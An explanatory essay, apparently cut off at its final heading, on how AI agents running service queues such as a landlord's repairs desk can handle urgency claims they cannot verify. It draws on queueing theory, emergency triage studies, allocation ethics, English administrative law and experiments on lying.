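# How AI agents running queues should handle claims of urgency they cannot check

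## What an urgency claim does to a queue

Public bodies and companies increasingly let AI agents run their queues. An AI agent here is a language-model system that can act as well as answer. It reads a request, opens a case and can move that case up or down a list. Some people in a queue make an urgency claim, which is a statement that they need earlier treatment because waiting their normal turn would cause serious harm. An agent usually has only the claimant's words to go on, and often cannot find out in time whether they are true.

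Suppose an AI agent runs a landlord's repairs desk. It schedules jobs in the order they arrive and tells tenants so. A tenant writes that the heating has failed, there is a newborn at home, and somebody needs to come tomorrow. Eight other households are already waiting.

A posted rule is the published order or criteria by which an organisation serves a queue or gives out a good. This desk's posted rule is arrival order, so sending the heating engineer to the newborn's home first would be an exception, meaning a decision to treat one case differently from what the posted rule requires. If the landlord had published a rule that put heating failures in homes with babies first, the same decision would follow the rule. Even with that better rule, the agent would know only how to treat a true claim, and would still have nothing but the tenant's word for the boiler and the baby.

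### Agents already in the job

In November 2026, the British company Ring Verity launched a phone agent similar to this desk. It takes out-of-hours calls for housing associations and councils, as Loc (2026) reported in *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers*. The agent logs leaks, heating failures and broken door locks as emergencies, and asks whether anyone in the home is elderly, disabled, unwell or a young child before it books an on-call worker. It leaves minor repairs, such as a dripping tap, for working hours. The company is offering landlords 30-day pilots, so there is no record yet of how the agent handles doubtful calls.

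Worcestershire County Council already uses an agent to vet applications for concessionary bus passes. It flags wrong photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address, with human oversight before the final decision. In its first eight months, it handled almost 2,500 applications and nearly 7,500 documents, according to Lepone (2026), *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*. The agent can check an applicant's details against these documents, but if she added that she needed the pass by Monday to reach a hospital appointment, a proof of address would not show whether that was true. Agents may face similar claims about doctors' appointments next. *AI Could Soon Help You Skip the 8am Scramble* (Droitwich Standard, July 2026) reports that health chiefs plan an AI tool in the NHS App to end the morning rush for slots.

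### What the agent cannot check

A claim is unverifiable if checking it is impossible, can't be done in time, or would take too much effort or money. The tenant's message contains an example of each.

The statement that a week's wait would harm the baby is a prediction, and if the engineer comes tomorrow, nobody will ever learn whether it was right. Evidence can make it more or less likely, but this part of the claim can't be verified even in principle. The same is true of most statements about how much pain or fear somebody is in.

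An engineer at the door could establish in minutes whether the boiler has failed. But the tenants are queuing for engineers' visits, so sending one to check a claim before deciding who goes first already grants most of the priority. Staff who handle US disability benefits face similar time pressure. Under the Social Security Administration's *Dire Need* instructions, when a claimant reports having no food or medicine, the case is assigned for review by the next business day, and staff accept the report unless they have evidence against it.

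The claim about the baby is easier to check. The landlord could ask for a birth certificate or a midwife's letter and might have it within a day. But the request would send a family with a newborn on an errand, somebody would have to read the document, and every honest claimant would have to go through this so that the landlord could catch the dishonest ones. England's housing ministry, MHCLG, has decided that this is too great a burden in social housing. Its guidance on sorting hazards by seriousness, *Awaab's Law* (2026), says that tenants need not supply medical evidence and that social landlords should generally take reports of vulnerability "at face value". The regulations behind the guidance also limit how far those landlords could run a desk like the one in the example. Landlords must make an emergency hazard safe within 24 hours, whatever the household's place in the line, if need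 be by lending heaters while they fix the boiler.

### Asking for speed and asking for more

The landlord already owes the tenant the repair, and she is asking for it sooner. If she asked for a new boiler when her lease covers only repairs, the baby's age would not entitle her to one.

The US Social Security Administration treats a request for speed separately from a request for benefits. Under its *Critical Case Procedures* for appeals, an allegation that the claimant's illness is terminal is enough to speed up the case, but an adjudicator must still work through the usual steps to decide whether the person is disabled. The agency can speed up a case on an allegation alone because that decision is partly reversible. A manager can remove the designation if the case turns out not to be critical, whereas recovering a benefit already paid is much harder.

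The separation no longer holds when the thing people are queuing for runs out. If the landlord has one spare heater, or a clinic has one appointment left before a holiday, serving one person first means somebody else goes without. In a repairs queue everyone gets served eventually, so giving one person priority only makes others wait longer.

### Why priority is never free

The Social Security Administration's *Critical Case Procedures* for US disability hearings give critical cases the first open slots and the first offer of slots that others cancel. Each of those slots would otherwise have gone to another claimant.

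Queueing theory makes the trade exact. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, divided the people in a queue into priority groups. For each group k, let ρₖ be its load, meaning its average number of arrivals per week multiplied by the average length of its jobs in weeks. Let Wₖ be the group's average wait before a job starts. Kleinrock proved that the sum

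ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + …

is the same for every order of service in a large class. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, gives its value as ρR/(1 − ρ). Here ρ is the total load, and R is the average time left on the job in progress when a new request arrives, counted as zero if the worker is idle.

Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, shows why reordering a queue cannot change the total wait, weighted by job length, by swapping two neighbours in the line. Suppose a one-day job stands just ahead of a half-day job. After the swap, the one-day job waits half a day longer and the half-day job waits a full day less. Each change multiplied by the length of its job comes to one half, so the two cancel. Repeated swaps of neighbours can turn any order into any other, so the weighted total is the same in every order.

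In the same example, the swap cut the total unweighted wait by half a day because the shorter job went first. The unweighted average wait therefore stays the same only if priority jobs and ordinary jobs take equally long on average. If heating repairs take longer than tap repairs, putting them first raises the unweighted average.

Now put numbers on the repairs desk. Nine jobs arrive in an average week and one worker has capacity for ten, so the load is 0.9 and an average job takes 0.7 days. Requests arrive at random, job lengths vary at random in the same way for everyone, and the worker never breaks off a job once it has begun. (In the textbooks this is an M/M/1 queue without preemption.) A new request finds a job in progress nine times out of ten. Under the model's assumptions that job has another 0.7 days to run on average, however long ago it started, so R = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 days. In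 arrival order the average wait is

W = R / (1 − ρ) = 0.63 / 0.1 = 6.3 days.

Suppose the agent gives some tenants priority, and let ρ₁ be their load and ρ₂ the load of the rest. A priority tenant waits for the job in progress and for the priority jobs already in line, which amount on average to ρ₁W₁ days of work. That gives W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁. An ordinary tenant waits for the job in progress, for all the jobs in line, and then for every priority job that turns up in the meantime: W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂. Solving the two equations yields Virtamo's formulas:

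W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

If one tenant in ten gets priority, ρ₁ is 0.09. Tenants with priority then wait 0.63/0.91, or about 0.69 days, and the rest wait 0.63/0.091, or about 6.9 days. The table shows the waits for this share and larger ones.

| Share with priority | Their wait (days) | Everyone else's wait (days) | Average over all tenants (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.3 | 6.3 |
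| 10% | 0.7 | 6.9 | 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 6.923 = 6.3 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.5 × 1.145 + 0.5 × 11.455 = 6.3 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 33 | 0.9 × 3.316 + 0.1 × 33.158 = 6.3 |
| All | 6.3 | – | 6.3 |

When 10% of tenants get priority, each of them waits 5.6 days less than they would in arrival order. The other 90% each wait about 15 hours longer, which few of them would notice. When 90% get priority, they save only three days each, and the remaining 10% wait almost 27 days longer.

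The ordinary wait is ten times the priority wait in every row that has both waits, because W₂/W₁ equals 1/(1 − ρ) and the load is the same throughout. So the more tenants have priority, the more each of the others could gain by claiming it too, from about six days when a tenth have it to about 30 when nine-tenths do. Tenants can claim urgency in one sentence, and chatbots will now write it for them.

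Most of the damage occurs because the desk is so busy. If five jobs arrived each week instead of nine, the wait in arrival order would be 0.7 days, and giving a tenth of tenants priority would delay the others by less than an hour each. Urgency claims become a hard problem at desks that run close to capacity, where people have the most reason to make them.

### Where the law bends

The law holds under three conditions, which Dijkstra took from a version by the computer scientist Tony Hoare: no worker stands idle while somebody waits, nobody breaks off a job, and the order of service affects neither when requests arrive nor how long jobs take. Dijkstra added that with several workers the result is "not quite correct". Suppose two workers receive three jobs at the same time, and the jobs take one, one and two days. If both short jobs go first, the long one waits a day and the weighted total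 is 2. If the long job and one short job go first, the other short job waits a day and the total is 1. For a landlord with a team of engineers, the table is therefore an approximation.

With a priority lane, the condition about arrivals is the doubtful one, because a faster lane gives people a reason to ask for it. English hospitals faced this problem after April 2000, when a national scheme promised patients with suspected lung cancer a specialist appointment within two weeks of referral. Lewis, Le Jeune and Baldwin (2005), in *Under utilisation of the 2-week wait initiative for lung cancer*, examined the records of 1,044 patients referred to Nottingham City Hospital in the year before the scheme and the two years after. Before the scheme, the hospital saw 84% of all these referrals within two weeks. Once the scheme began, it saw every patient referred through the scheme in time. But doctors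 still sent well over a third of patients by the older urgent route, and the hospital saw only 75.5% of those patients within two weeks in the scheme's first year and 60.9% in its second.

The formulas predict this pattern, but Nottingham is not a clean test of them. Referrals rose from 286 to 404 a year over the period, and the median wait for a first visit rose from seven days to nine even though the hospital had appointed another consultant. Lewis and colleagues thought that new national referral guidelines, introduced alongside the scheme, had probably generated much of the increase in referrals. Some of the delay outside the fast lane would have happened without it.

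### Two errors and who bears them

An agent that cannot check a claim can err by giving priority to a case that was not urgent (a false grant) or by denying it to one that was (a wrongful refusal).

Honest claims can lead to false grants of urgency. In the second year at Nottingham, only 4% of referrals fell outside the official criteria for urgency, but 54% of the patients turned out not to have cancer. About half of those patients still needed to see a specialist. A tenant can also report a dead boiler in good faith when the fault is a tripped switch.

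When an agent grants a false claim, the people further back each wait a little longer, and the delay is hard to notice. Moving the newborn's household ahead of the eight others saves it about 5.6 days and adds 0.7 days to each of the others' waits. If the boiler was fine, those eight households waited longer for no reason and will never know it. Official statistics can miss the delay too. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the waiting times sent to the government covered only patients inside the two-week scheme, so they left out the patients whose waits had grown longer.

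A wrongful refusal leaves a single household without heating for those same 5.6 days. The two errors cause the same total delay, as the conservation law requires, but one can do much more harm than the other, because a day without heating hurts a newborn more than a day with a dripping tap hurts anyone.

The total harm from waiting depends heavily on who is left out of the priority group. Suppose, using invented weights, that one home in ten is like the newborn's, and that a day's wait there does ten times the harm of a day's wait elsewhere. Per ten jobs, arrival order then produces 120 units of harm, and giving priority only to the urgent home reduces this to 69. As long as the urgent home is always included, giving more tenants priority loses only part of that gain. The total is 73 if half the tenants get priority and 93 if nine in ten do. But if nine in ten get priority and the urgent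 home is the one left out, the total is 361. This could happen because the agent refused that household or because the household never thought to ask.

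## Writing the rule on who goes first

The figures for the newborn's home were based on the assumption that a day's wait there does ten times the harm of a day's wait elsewhere. The landlord should choose that number, or at least a ranking that implies one, before the first claim arrives. An AI agent that weighs each message as it comes will apply some ranking anyway, but nobody will have agreed to it and tenants won't know what it is.

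### What urgency measures

Urgency here means how much worse the outcome gets with each day of delay. Severity is how bad things are already. Suppose a burst pipe has ruined a tenant's carpets and she has shut off the water to that pipe. She has lost a great deal, but waiting another week would only leave her with bare floors for longer. A slow drip above a fuse box has done almost no damage so far but could start a fire tonight.

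Need is how much a person lacks, or how much they would gain from getting the service at all. A household with rotten window frames may gain more from new windows than a family with a newborn would from a boiler repair. But the household will gain nearly as much if the windows come in June instead of May.

Desert is what a person merits, for example by paying the rent on time or by not having broken the boiler herself. *First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum, 2020), an analysis of the ethics of waiting time, largely sets aside the idea that waiting patiently is a form of merit. People often can't choose how long they wait, and a long wait may show only that someone had the time to spare.

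Facts alone do not settle how urgent a case is. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) makes this point about "medical need". Biology determines a patient's prognosis, but somebody must still judge how much each outcome matters. Similarly, a surveyor can estimate how fast damp will spread through a child's bedroom, but the landlord must decide whether a week of damp is worse than a week without hot water.

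### Four principles for ordering a queue

Writing about how to allocate organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds, Persad and colleagues called a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it includes something that should not count. They argued that a larger system can still use an insufficient principle, but that a flawed one spoils any system that contains it.

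They judged arrival order to be flawed in practice because it favours people who are well off, who hear about a service sooner, travel faster and can queue without missing work or finding childcare. Nobody has to travel to the repairs desk, but a tenant who writes fluent English and has her phone to hand will still get a place in line sooner than one who doesn't.

John and Millum accept that this happens but argue that it isn't inevitable. An organiser can replace a physical queue with a virtual one, let disabled people go ahead, or help those who struggle to apply. Rich people can also exploit the alternatives. Some wealthy American patients join transplant lists in several regions, which gives them more chances at an organ.

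Their case for arrival order starts with the point that an organiser can serve the first person at once, without finding out who else wants the good or how much each would gain. People in the line can also see roughly how long they will wait and decide whether to stay.

Arrival order also spreads the waiting more evenly than any other order that wastes no capacity. In John and Millum's example, two patients join a transplant list each day and one organ becomes available each day. In arrival order, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients trade places, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The total is nine days either way, but the squared differences from the average add up to 5.5 in arrival order and 9.5 after the trade. John and Millum say the argument works only if a day's wait is equally bad for everyone. They would also take into account that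 waiting is much worse for some people, where an organiser can easily learn this.

John and Millum also don't think that a longer wait in itself strengthens anyone's claim. A shopper with two items who pushes in front of someone with a full trolley makes people angry. If she uses an express checkout instead, nobody feels wronged, even though she still leaves before people who arrived earlier. John and Millum attribute the difference to the rules in force. People in a queue hold back for one another's benefit, and somebody who cuts in exploits their restraint. An organiser who sets up a queue has also made a commitment to the people in it, which is a strong reason to keep to its rules.

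If the landlord's posted rule puts homes with newborns first, the eight households ahead of the newborn's family in the repairs queue have no grounds for complaint. If the posted rule is arrival order and the agent moves the family up on its own initiative, the landlord has broken its word to those eight households.

Persad and colleagues would replace arrival order with a lottery among people whose claims are roughly equal. A lottery is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. Used alone, it could give an organ to someone who would gain four months of life instead of someone who would gain 40 years. John and Millum reply that a lottery is fair because the organiser has no reason to expect any particular person to win, and because no fixed trait such as a surname decides the result. A queue can meet both conditions, as in their example of a short-staffed ward where nurses answer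 call buttons in the order patients pressed them. A lottery would also cause delays at a repairs desk, because requests arrive throughout the day and the landlord would have to hold them until there were enough to draw from.

In medicine, treating the worst-off first usually means treating the sickest first. Emergency rooms and the systems that allocate livers and hearts do this. Persad and colleagues rejected the principle for goods in lasting shortage, because a liver given to today's sickest patient may be unavailable to someone who is healthier now but will be just as sick next year. The principle also takes no account of how much the treatment will help. The objection about shortage is weaker at a repairs desk, where everyone is eventually served, but part of it still applies. If engineers always go to whoever is worst off this morning, a small leak will get attention only once it has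 brought down a ceiling. That is a reason to rank jobs by how much harm delay will add, rather than by how bad they already are.

Under the greatest-benefit principle, a good goes where it saves the most lives or the most years of life. Persad and colleagues thought the principle relevant but insufficient, because a total does not reflect how the benefits are distributed. The principle could favour giving an extra year to somebody who has already lived many years over giving one to somebody who would otherwise die young.

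They concluded that no single principle is enough. John and Millum defend arrival order but would also combine it with other principles, using it to choose between people whose claims are otherwise about equal. A landlord can do the same by sorting jobs into categories by how much harm a delay would do, and serving each category in arrival order.

### Dividing the cost of delay by the length of the job

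In a queue where everyone eventually gets served, the greatest-benefit principle means minimizing the total harm from waiting. Scheduling theory has an exact rule for this, called the cμ ("c-mu") rule. Let c be the harm done by each day a job remains unfinished, and let μ be the number of such jobs a worker can complete per day, so a job that takes half a day has a μ of 2. Under the rule, the worker takes the job with the largest c × μ, which is its daily harm divided by its length in days.

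Suppose job A costs 5 a day and takes two days, while job B costs 3 a day and takes half a day. A does more harm per day, but its index is 5/2 = 2.5 and B's is 3/0.5 = 6. The totals are

B first: 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 2.5 = 14

A first: 5 × 2 + 3 × 2.5 = 17.5

The swap that Dijkstra used for Kleinrock's law explains the result. Putting B first delays A by half a day, which adds 2.5 to the total harm. Putting A first delays B by two days, which adds 6. The difference between the totals is therefore 3.5. For any two jobs with lengths s₁ and s₂ and harm per unit of waiting time c₁ and c₂, job 1 should go first if c₁s₂ > c₂s₁, or equivalently if c₁/s₁ > c₂/s₂. Kleinrock's law allows the order to change the total harm because it fixes the total wait weighted by job length, while the total harm weights each wait by c.

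*Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the rule is optimal for a stream of new jobs: requests arrive at random, job lengths vary at random, each day of delay does the same harm for any job of a given type, and the worker can break off one job to start another.

Dividing by length can put minor repairs ahead of serious ones. If a boiler repair takes a day and each day of waiting causes 10 units of harm, its index is 10. If replacing a tap washer takes a twentieth of a day and each day of waiting causes 1 unit of harm, its index is 20, so the washer goes first. One washer hardly matters to the family without heating, but a dozen would delay the engineer by more than half a day, and the rule would put all of them first. A landlord can reasonably refuse to add up small harms across many people and hold that no number of dripping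 taps outweighs a cold baby. The landlord can act on this view by putting such heating failures in a category that goes first however long the repair takes.

The daily cost of a fault can also change. A widely used extension of the cμ rule takes the cost at the present moment, and it works well when a queue is close to capacity. Li and colleagues show that it can fail badly in ordinary traffic if some jobs have deadlines. Suppose a tenant comes home from hospital on Friday and needs a working stairlift by then. Delay costs nothing until Friday and a great deal afterwards, so a desk that looks only at today's cost will ignore the job until it is already late. Their own index looks ahead:

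index = μ × E[c(t + X)]

Here t is the job's age, E means the average, and X, the look-ahead, is a random time that averages 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which jobs of that type arrive. For a worker who can do ten jobs a week, the average look-ahead is about 0.8 days for a type of job that arrives once a week and 1.4 days for one that arrives five times a week. The busier the desk is with such jobs, the earlier it should start on them. In Li and colleagues' simulations, this index outperformed all earlier rules of thumb. A landlord can use the idea without the formula, but the agent has to ask tenants whether a date matters.

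Li and colleagues also proved that jobs of the same type should go in arrival order if the daily cost of a job's wait never falls over time, because the oldest job then costs at least as much per day as any newer one. This supports arrival order within a category independently of John and Millum's fairness argument.

These results assume that the desk knows each job's true type. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies queues in which a model predicts the type and is sometimes wrong, as when a platform sorts online comments for human moderators. It proves that treating the predictions as true gives a worse order than necessary, and that a better rule adjusts the harm of delay for the model's known error rates. Suppose each day of delay does 10 units of harm for an urgent job and 1 for a routine one, and that 80% of the jobs an agent labels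 urgent really are. The average harm per day for jobs labelled urgent is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. If one in 20 jobs labelled routine is in fact urgent, the average for that label is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. The labels therefore justify giving a job marked urgent less than six times the weight of one marked routine, instead of ten times.

### From delay costs to visible signs

Tenants can't put a number on the harm each day of delay does, and an agent that guessed one for each message would again be ranking cases by a standard nobody had agreed to. Emergency departments handle the same problem by basing urgency on signs a nurse can observe.

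In the Manchester Triage System, which doctors and nurses in that city devised in the 1990s, the nurse picks one of 53 flowcharts to match the patient's complaint. *Manchester Triage System*, an evidence review by Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad (2026), describes the rest of the process. The nurse works through a list of signs, such as breathing rate or severity of pain, to assign the patient one of five colours. Red patients should see a doctor immediately, and blue patients within 240 minutes. Any high-risk sign puts the patient in a higher category. A nurse who thinks the result is wrong may override it but must justify and document the change. Polish regulations set time limits of 0, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes for the five colours, according to *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* (2026).

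Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index instead. Its top two levels are for patients in danger, and only these have time limits. Nurses sort the other patients by how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, each will probably use. The Manchester system is the closer model for a repairs desk, because the number of tradespeople a job requires is a weak indicator of the harm caused by waiting for them.

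### How often triage goes wrong

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the triage level nurses gave each patient with the care that patient went on to need. The study covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses had placed 28.9% of patients too high (over-triage) and 3.3% too low (under-triage).

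The 3.3% understates the problem because most patients in an emergency department are not critically ill, so even a high rate of missed emergencies barely raises it. Triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients, and under-triage was three times as common at the worst hospital as at the best. These figures rely on hindsight the nurses didn't have, and some of the over-triage was surely sensible caution at the time. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies and found a smaller but still serious gap. About one in five of the patients who soon died or went into intensive care had not been classed as high-risk.

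It makes sense to lean towards over-triage if the urgent category stays small enough, because leaving out a home like the one with the newborn does far more harm than including a few homes that could have waited.

Over-triage increases when patients rate themselves. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026) gave 2,274 stable walk-in patients at a Turkish hospital a tablet with yes-or-no questions based on Manchester signs. Clinicians who had not seen the answers then assessed the same patients. The tablet put 43.3% of patients in the "very urgent" category, while the clinicians put 13.6% there. Measured against the clinicians' ratings, the tablet rated 51.1% of patients too high and 6.3% too low. Nothing suggests that these patients were lying. Higher pain scores were associated with over-triage, and for several complaints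 a score of eight out of ten was enough to put a patient in the "very urgent" category.

In the study, the tablet put 84% of patients in the top two urgency categories, while clinicians put 54% there. At the repairs desk, a rise of that size would increase the average wait from 1.2 days to 2.5 for priority jobs and from 12 days to 25 for all others. Since tenants will be reporting repair problems themselves, the landlord should choose signs they can read off or count, such as the temperature on a thermostat, and avoid asking them to rate severity from one to ten.

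The errors also depend on who applies the scale. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared how nurses and two AI models, both since superseded, rated 1,505 children, using a physician's rating as the standard. Grok 3, one of the models, rated 36.3% of the children too high, while the nurses rated 34.5% too low. A landlord can't assume that a new agent will err in the same direction as the staff it replaces or its own previous version.

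The same sign can also mean different things for different people. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 stays at one American hospital. Patients aged 80 and over were about twice as likely to die or need intensive care as patients aged 18 to 64 whom nurses had placed at the same levels. A repairs rule that lists only faults would also miss such differences, so it should have the agent ask who lives in the home.

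The share of patients placed in the most urgent triage categories doesn't have to grow much over time. Gräff, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, followed 355,135 patients at a hospital in Bonn. Nurses put 14% of patients in the top two categories in 2014 and 17% in 2023, and the scale predicted admissions about as well at the end as at the start. The hospital retrained its nurses twice a year and regularly audited a random 2% of their decisions. The study had no comparison hospital, so it can't show how much of the stability was due to the audits.

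### A published category or open discretion

The landlord could avoid most of this work by telling the agent to put urgent cases first and letting it decide which those are. The legal economist Louis Kaplow called this kind of instruction a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards. "No heating in a home with a baby: 24 hours" is a rule. "Urgent cases first" is a standard, because a tenant finds out what counts as urgent only when she gets her appointment.

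Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to predict how they will be treated. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules for situations that come up often, such as boiler failures in winter. AI agents weaken part of this argument, since an agent can apply a vague standard to thousands of messages at very little cost. But under a vague standard, a tenant still can't tell whether to wait for the landlord or buy a heater, and a manager who finds that the agent treated two similar messages differently has no rule to show which decision was wrong.

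Kaplow treated the amount of detail as a separate choice. A rule can have two categories or 53 flowcharts, but even a detailed rule will include some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should include. It may give priority to a home with a baby and a broken boiler when the baby is staying with grandparents until the boiler works. It may also class a loss of power to a tenant's kitchen sockets as routine, even though she says her insulin is in the fridge.

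English law requires public bodies to consider exceptions to their policies. The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords. The ministry gave grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had bought large numbers of gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges allowed the policy. Lord Reid said that an authority with many similar applications may follow what amounts to a rule, provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The authority need not hold an oral hearing, and it may still refuse after listening.

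The principle applies to public authorities using discretion given to them by law, so it covers a council's housing department more clearly than a private landlord. But any landlord has reason to follow it, because nobody can list every emergency in advance. An agent that only checks messages against a list will turn the insulin user away unless it also forwards messages that don't match to someone who can act on them. Lord Reid had human officials in mind, so a council that lets only software consider these requests would be taking a legal risk.

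What counts as new information depends on what the rule already covers. If the rule mentions babies, a tenant's having a baby isn't new information, and the agent can apply the rule to her. Detailed rules are useful because they leave fewer situations for a person to decide.

### A model rule for the repairs desk

A landlord could post the following rule. The time limits are examples, though social landlords in England must already make emergency hazards safe within 24 hours.

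| Category | Signs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Water reaching electrical fittings; an outside door that won't lock; no heating and a room below 16°C, in a home with a child under five, a pregnant woman, anyone over 65 or anyone with an illness that cold makes worse | Safe within 24 hours |
| Urgent | No heating or hot water in any other home; a leak that is spreading; the only toilet out of use | 3 days |
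| Dated | A fault that will do serious harm from a known date, such as a tenant's return from hospital | Before that date |
| Routine | Everything else | 28 days |

The agent assigns the category from the signs a tenant reports, and chooses the higher one if a sign is unclear. Within each category, jobs go in arrival order, except for dated jobs, which go in date order. John and Millum point out that no natural fact determines when a wait begins, so the rule has to define it. Here the wait begins with the tenant's first report by any channel, which protects people who phone, get cut off and try again later.

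Only the duty repairs manager may give a job higher or lower priority than the table does, and must record the reason. If a tenant gives a reason for speed that the table doesn't mention, the agent passes it to the manager the same day and tells the tenant so. Every three months the landlord checks a random 2% of the agent's decisions and reads all the manager's recorded exceptions. If a reason keeps recurring, the landlord adds it to the table.

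Under this rule the newborn's family gets an emergency visit with no exception at all, provided the thermostat reads below 16°C.

The landlord must also check that it can keep the limits it posts. In the earlier model of the desk, one worker handles nine jobs a week with capacity for ten and never breaks off a job. If emergencies go first, the chance that one of them waits longer than t days for a start is

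ρ × e^(−(μ − λ₁)t)

where ρ is the total load of 0.9, μ is the number of jobs the worker can do in a day and λ₁ is the number of emergencies that arrive in a day. If one job in ten is an emergency, μ − λ₁ is 1.3, and the chance of waiting more than a day is 0.9 × e^(−1.3), or about one in four. Putting emergencies at the head of the line is therefore not enough to meet a 24-hour limit. If the worker breaks off ordinary jobs for emergencies, the load of emergencies alone, 0.09, replaces ρ in the formula, and the chance falls to about one in 40. The posted rule should tell tenants that an engineer may leave a routine job half-finished for this reason, and the landlord will need an on-call contractor for the emergencies that still can't wait.

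## What happens when claims are trusted and when they are policed

Under the posted rule, an engineer visits within 24 hours if a home has a newborn, no heating and a room below 16°C. The agent still has only the tenant's word for these facts. How far it should rely on that word depends on the base rate, the share of urgency claims in the queue that are true.

The base rate depends on how common urgent cases are as well as on how honest people are. Let u be the share of tenants whose cases are urgent, h the share of those tenants who say so, and f the share of all other tenants who claim urgency anyway. Then

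base rate = u × h / (u × h + (1 − u) × f)

Suppose one tenant in ten has an urgent case, and every tenant who has one says so. If 5% of the others also claim urgency, 100 tenants produce ten true claims and 4.5 false ones, so 69% of claims are true. If 10% of the others do, 53% are true. When urgent cases are this rare, almost half the claims can be false even if nine tenants in ten are honest.

Most of the evidence on f and h comes from benefit programmes, where people ask for money rather than faster service. A false claim there can be worth thousands of dollars, while at the repairs desk it gains a tenant about six days. That should make lying rarer at the desk. But a benefits office can often look up what a claimant earned, while the repairs desk has no record that would show whether a tenant's bedroom is cold.

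### Fraud, mistakes and exaggeration

A tenant who reports a dead boiler when hers works is committing fraud. If the boiler is off because of a tripped switch, she has made an honest mistake. If one radiator is cold and she writes that the flat has no heating, she is exaggerating. All three count towards f, but they need different remedies. Warning a tenant about penalties won't help if she doesn't know about the switch, but asking her to check it might avoid a visit.

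Official figures often merge the three. In 2020 the US created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover. Federal News Network reported a later US Labor Department estimate that nearly 36% of the programme's spending was improper, which is not the same as fraudulent. According to AEI's *Labor Department Report Finds Pandemic Unemployment Program Had a Staggering 36 Percent* (2023), a blog post from a conservative think tank, 17.0% of payments were known overpayments and another 17.4% were payments whose validity nobody could determine, in some cases because the states had not collected or kept the documents. Some of the money in the second group surely went to people who were entitled to it.

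The count of fraud also depends on who is counting. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), from the audit office of the US Congress, covered all the country's unemployment programmes during the pandemic. States had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments and classed $5.3 billion of that as fraud. GAO matched a sample of payments against other federal records and estimated fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of everything paid. The Labor Department objected that the estimate was probably too high, and GAO stood by it. Even if the true figure were half of GAO's lower bound, the states would have identified only about a tenth of it. An operator will be far too trusting if they take the number of proven frauds as the number of false claims, and too suspicious if they count every claim without paperwork as false.

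### Lying when nobody can check

Economists have run experiments to test whether people lie when lying earns them money and nobody can catch them. Each participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private and is paid more for reporting a better result. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but knows what results to expect from an honest group. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 of these studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries.

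They put all the results on one scale, where 0 is the average payoff of an honest group and 1 is the payoff if everyone reports the best result. The average score was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a coin toss in which heads pays, this score means about 62 people in 100 report heads, when we would expect only 50 to toss it. If nobody who tossed heads reports tails, about 12 of the 50 who tossed tails lied, which makes f about 23%.

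In the coin toss, 50 of the 62 claims are true, a base rate of 81%. With the same value of f, only about 33% of claims at the repairs desk would be true, because nine in ten tenants there have no urgent case and so could gain from a false claim.

That is probably too gloomy, because people lie less when the outcome they would have to claim is rare. Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 people, some of whom drew from an urn with winning and losing outcomes. When the share of winning outcomes rose from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers tested many possible explanations, and only two models fit the results. Both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. Somebody who reports a rare win looks more like a liar, so fewer people are willing to report one.

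The wish to be seen as honest also explains another result. In one version, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see which answers were lies. They could not link the answers to names, and nobody faced a penalty. People still lied less than when the draw was private. Tenants may therefore be more truthful if they know the engineer will see the boiler, even if the landlord never punishes anyone.

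The amount people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but larger sums hardly changed behaviour. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter, and people behaved much the same. This matters for a queue, where every false claim takes time from somebody else.

The experiments probably overestimate how honest people would be at a repairs desk. Losing a coin toss is no hardship, while somebody who has waited two weeks for a plumber may feel entitled to exaggerate. Abeler and colleagues also left out any study in which people could decide whether to take part after learning the rules. A real fast lane is open to anyone who hears about it, including people who come because nobody checks.

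### Sick notes in Sweden

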